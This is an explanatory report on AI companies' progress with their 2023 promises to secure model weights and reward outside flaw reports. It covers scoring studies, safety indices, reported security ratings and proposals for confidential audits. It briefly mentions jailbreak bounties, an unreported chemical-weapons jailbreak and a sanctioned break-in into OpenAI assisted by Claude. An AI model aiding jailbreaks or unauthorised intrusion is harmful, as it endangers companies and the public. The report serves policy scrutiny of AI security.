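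On average, the companies met 52 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 and Apple last with 4. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at about 17 per cent, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies earned no points for it, and no company earned the full three. The companies averaged 34 per cent on outside reporting, and eight scored zero.

| Company | Practices for securing weights | Insider programme | Limited access | Outside reports (of 2) | All indicators (of 30) |
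|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Adobe, Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 each |
| Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 16 |

The last column is the sum of the study's scores for the separate commitments. One passage in the study gives higher totals for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but those don't match its tables.

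All eight points for weight security went to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta was the only member without one.

### How OpenAI got two points out of three

In 2024 OpenAI published a description of how it secures its research systems, including a rule that more than one person must approve access to stored weights. Wang and colleagues gave the company one point for its secure research environment and one for controlling access. They found no company document describing a programme to detect insider threats, so they gave it no point for that, and OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67 per cent.

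OpenAI may well have had such a programme. The study's references include a 2024 news article by Rafieyan, "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". But news articles didn't count as evidence in the study, and a job advertisement wouldn't have shown that the programme was already running.

Anthropic was the only company to earn the point for an insider programme, but it did not earn the point for limiting access. In 2025 it publicly described its two-person approval for access to weights, which would probably have earned that point. Its score would then have risen from 67 to 100 per cent because it had published more, whether or not its security had changed.

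The researchers did not always accept a company's own account of its progress. Salesforce said its bug bounty encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems, so the researchers did not award the point.

The overall scores are a weak measure of security, because only three of the 30 indicators concern model weights. A company that left its weights completely unprotected could still score 90 per cent. Fourteen companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they had no models that produce either.

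### What does a zero mean?

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have had security measures. None of the companies had promised to report on how they protect weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may have kept quiet for security reasons.

Some of the companies also had little to protect. The researchers point out that the weights promise makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Others, such as Meta and Stability AI, let people download the weights of their main models, so they had to guard those weights mainly before release. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, although the 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful than a certain threshold, so a company with no model above it could score zero without breaking its promises.

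Still, the zero scores are a fair criticism of the companies' openness. For each of the three weight indicators, at least one company published a document that met it, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably publish more without weakening their defences. This is convincing for indicators this general, because a spy would already assume that a large AI company looks for insider threats, so confirming it reveals almost nothing.

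A score of 1 doesn't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI, for instance, launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it promised the White House that it would reward outside reports of flaws.

The 34 per cent average for outside reporting is too harsh in one respect. Under the White House text, companies could either set up bounties, contests or prizes, or include AI systems in an existing bounty, but the study counts these as two separate indicators. A company that fully followed one route would get only half marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each got exactly half. If either route is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, and the average rises to 50 per cent.

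In another respect the scoring is generous, because a company could earn both points without paying for reports of the "unsafe behaviors" that the pledge gave as its example. Microsoft got full marks, but as of the end of 2025 its Copilot bounty did not pay for harmful content on its own. The zeros for outside reporting are more damaging than those for weights, because if a careful search doesn't turn up a company's bounty, an outsider with a flaw to report probably won't find one either.

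### Trying the channels

In February 2024, Adam Jones checked whether companies answer reports of flaws by sending test reports through their channels and scoring each company out of 20. Such a test can reveal a dead address or an unread inbox, which Wang and colleagues' method would miss because a company's rules don't show whether anyone answers. But the results can mislead, since one slow reply may not be typical, and staff may treat an obviously harmless test report differently from a real one.

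Jones's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic started paying outsiders for universal jailbreaks only in August 2024, and OpenAI started in July 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated Jones's scoring across all the signatories. xAI did not sign the White House commitments, but it made a general promise in Seoul to encourage outside reports, and its silence about a chemical weapons jailbreak in October 2025 suggests that a new round of scoring would still be worth doing.

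On the first anniversary of the promises, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise her article as finding good evidence of technical work such as red-teaming, but less evidence of progress on outside reporting. The replies were brief, and the companies had an incentive to mention their best work.

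### The ratings of 2025 and 2026

Later ratings cover how companies manage dangerous AI in general, so they offer only indirect evidence on the two security promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, rates twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their rivals. The scores measure the quality of a company's plan, and a company might protect its weights much better than its framework requires or fail to do what the framework says.

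For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave the experts public documents on 37 indicators, grouped into six subjects, and questionnaire answers from five of the companies.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
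|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Bug bounties are one of six indicators under the subject of risk assessment, which also covers tests for dangerous abilities. The experts graded each subject as a whole and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, so readers can't tell from a C+ what they thought of a company's bounty. None of the six subjects deals only with the security of model weights.

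The comments are a little more specific. The Future of Life Institute lists bug bounties that cover "catastrophic risk factors" as progress by Meta. That seems at odds with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's finding that Meta still excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. Both may be right, because a bounty can cover other flaws that might lead to a catastrophe. But Meta would then be leaving out the most obvious way to misuse a chatbot.

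The institute also found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. It gave Anthropic credit for committing to outside audits and urged Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange them.

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes don't break either security promise, but they are a reason not to rely on voluntary promises that become hard to keep.

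Only four of the nine developers in the Index signed the White House pledges. The Index leaves out the other 12 signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft.

### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

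A company described as "at or just below" SL3 may meet that level, lack a single minor safeguard, or have a gap that would let a criminal gang take the weights. The published accounts do not specify which measures, if any, are missing.

As EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, the rating applies to the companies and not to particular models. A developer could keep an unreleased model on a few closely guarded machines while serving an older one from many data centres. The unreleased model could also be the more exposed of the two if researchers need constant access to it. A company-wide rating is therefore an uncertain guide to the security of unreleased weights, which the 2023 promise was mainly about.

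Two former officials criticised the companies by name. One of them, Brianna Rosen, worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a state such as China would take far more. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, which could slow their research. She also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help.

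Anne Neuberger, the former White House adviser, thinks the companies spend too little on security for the risks they describe. She told the newspaper that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That lack of access makes a precise rating unreliable, but the rating could be too high as easily as too low. An outside assessor may overlook a control that Anthropic has never described, or believe a published description without knowing the caveats Anthropic withheld.

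The objection also does little to answer the main criticism, since Anthropic itself says its controls are not designed to stop states that target it. It remains uncertain whether the companies can reliably stop criminals and insiders.

The rating is not entirely new either, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already placed frontier companies at about SL3. Earlier warnings were harsher but less specific. In 2024 researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and concluded that some leading labs had very poor defences against espionage, The Washington Times (2024) reported. They did not say which labs had which problems, to protect their sources. A later Gladstone report found that neither the labs nor existing data centres could keep weights safe from states, according to TIME's *Every AI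 Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. If a company disputes such a finding, readers cannot check who is right.

In one publicly known break-in, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. The researchers told the company they had found a way in, which is good news for the promise to reward outside reports. The break-in is a bad sign for the promise to protect weights, but it does not prove that the promise was broken, because a company's weights should sit behind further layers of security, and copying a model out is much harder than getting through the first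 layer.

### Is SL3 enough to keep the promise?

The 2023 promise included an insider threat programme, which implies something close to SL3. If the Financial Times report is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly kept that promise or fallen slightly short. That is a fairly good result on a literal reading of the promise, which was vague and had no deadline.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of its time, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It added that real assurance would need SL5, though it did not want a careful company to adopt that alone. The dangers have grown since then. In 2026 both companies trained models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and criminals are no longer the only thieves to plan for. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes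 a minimum standard for models used inside companies that would stop the usual operations of leading intelligence agencies. Neither company meets that standard, according to the reported ratings.

A company can keep the 2023 promise as worded and still protect its best model too weakly. The promise only requires it to guard the weights as carefully as its other secrets, although most of the damage from a stolen model might fall on other people.

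### Does security have to stay secret?

Developers have a good reason to hide the gaps in their defences, but this reason covers much less than most of them keep back.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Defences for model weights can't fully meet this standard, since they depend on people and on software with undiscovered flaws. But a foreign intelligence service could learn their general design by recruiting a single employee, so a defence that works only while its design is secret probably won't stop the most dangerous attackers.

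How much a thief would gain depends on the kind of detail, so different people could see different parts.

| Information | Value to a thief | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has an insider threat programme | Almost none | Everyone |
| Security level and date of the last outside test | Low, unless the level is very poor | Everyone |
| Roughly how many people can copy the weights | Low | Everyone |
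| Which systems lack a control | High | Auditor and regulator |
| Settings that trigger an alarm | Very high | Auditor, on the company's premises |

A confidential audit is the most practical way to check the last two. An independent assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement, reads the full security documents, interviews staff and tests the controls on the company's computers. The company receives the details and fixes the gaps, and the public learns who did the audit, what it covered and which level the company reached. This would meet Anthropic's objection, because the assessor would have the internal access that RAND reportedly lacked. It also fits existing practice in AI testing, since Hurel and colleagues' report for RUSI (2026) lists a model's "security posture" among the things an outside organisation can evaluate.

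Suppose a company claims that two people approve every request for weights, but 2 per cent of requests skip the second approval. An auditor who examines ten past requests at random has an 18 per cent chance of finding a violation (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 100 requests the chance is 87 per cent, so the auditor can test the claim quite well in a day or two without publishing any records.

An auditor can't detect an unrecorded copy by checking records, so the auditor should also hire teams to attempt a theft. To avoid risking the real weights, the company could store a worthless file of the same size under the same protection and challenge the teams to copy it out. The company could then publish how many teams tried, how long they had and how many succeeded, but not how they did it.

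Audits also have weaknesses. A regulator or an industry body should choose the auditor, to avoid the conflict of interest that Khan saw in OpenAI's proposal. The auditor's staff should leave their notes on the company's premises, so that spies can't steal them from the audit firm. A good result becomes outdated when the company moves its models to a new cloud.

Government officials could also do the checking. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted security reports, but the public would learn the result only if the Office published at least a short verdict for each company.

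As a simpler remedy for future promises, Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report within, say, six months on what it did to keep each one. The report should also make clear what the company changed because of the promise. For weight security, one page would be enough to answer the study's three questions and give the date of the last independent test.

A company could keep the full details of its security secret for a few years and still let people check its honesty later. It would write a complete security report now but publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. Once the company had replaced the defences in the report, it would release the text, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. This would not stop a theft this year, but managers would have less reason to exaggerate if they knew that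 outsiders would eventually read the report.
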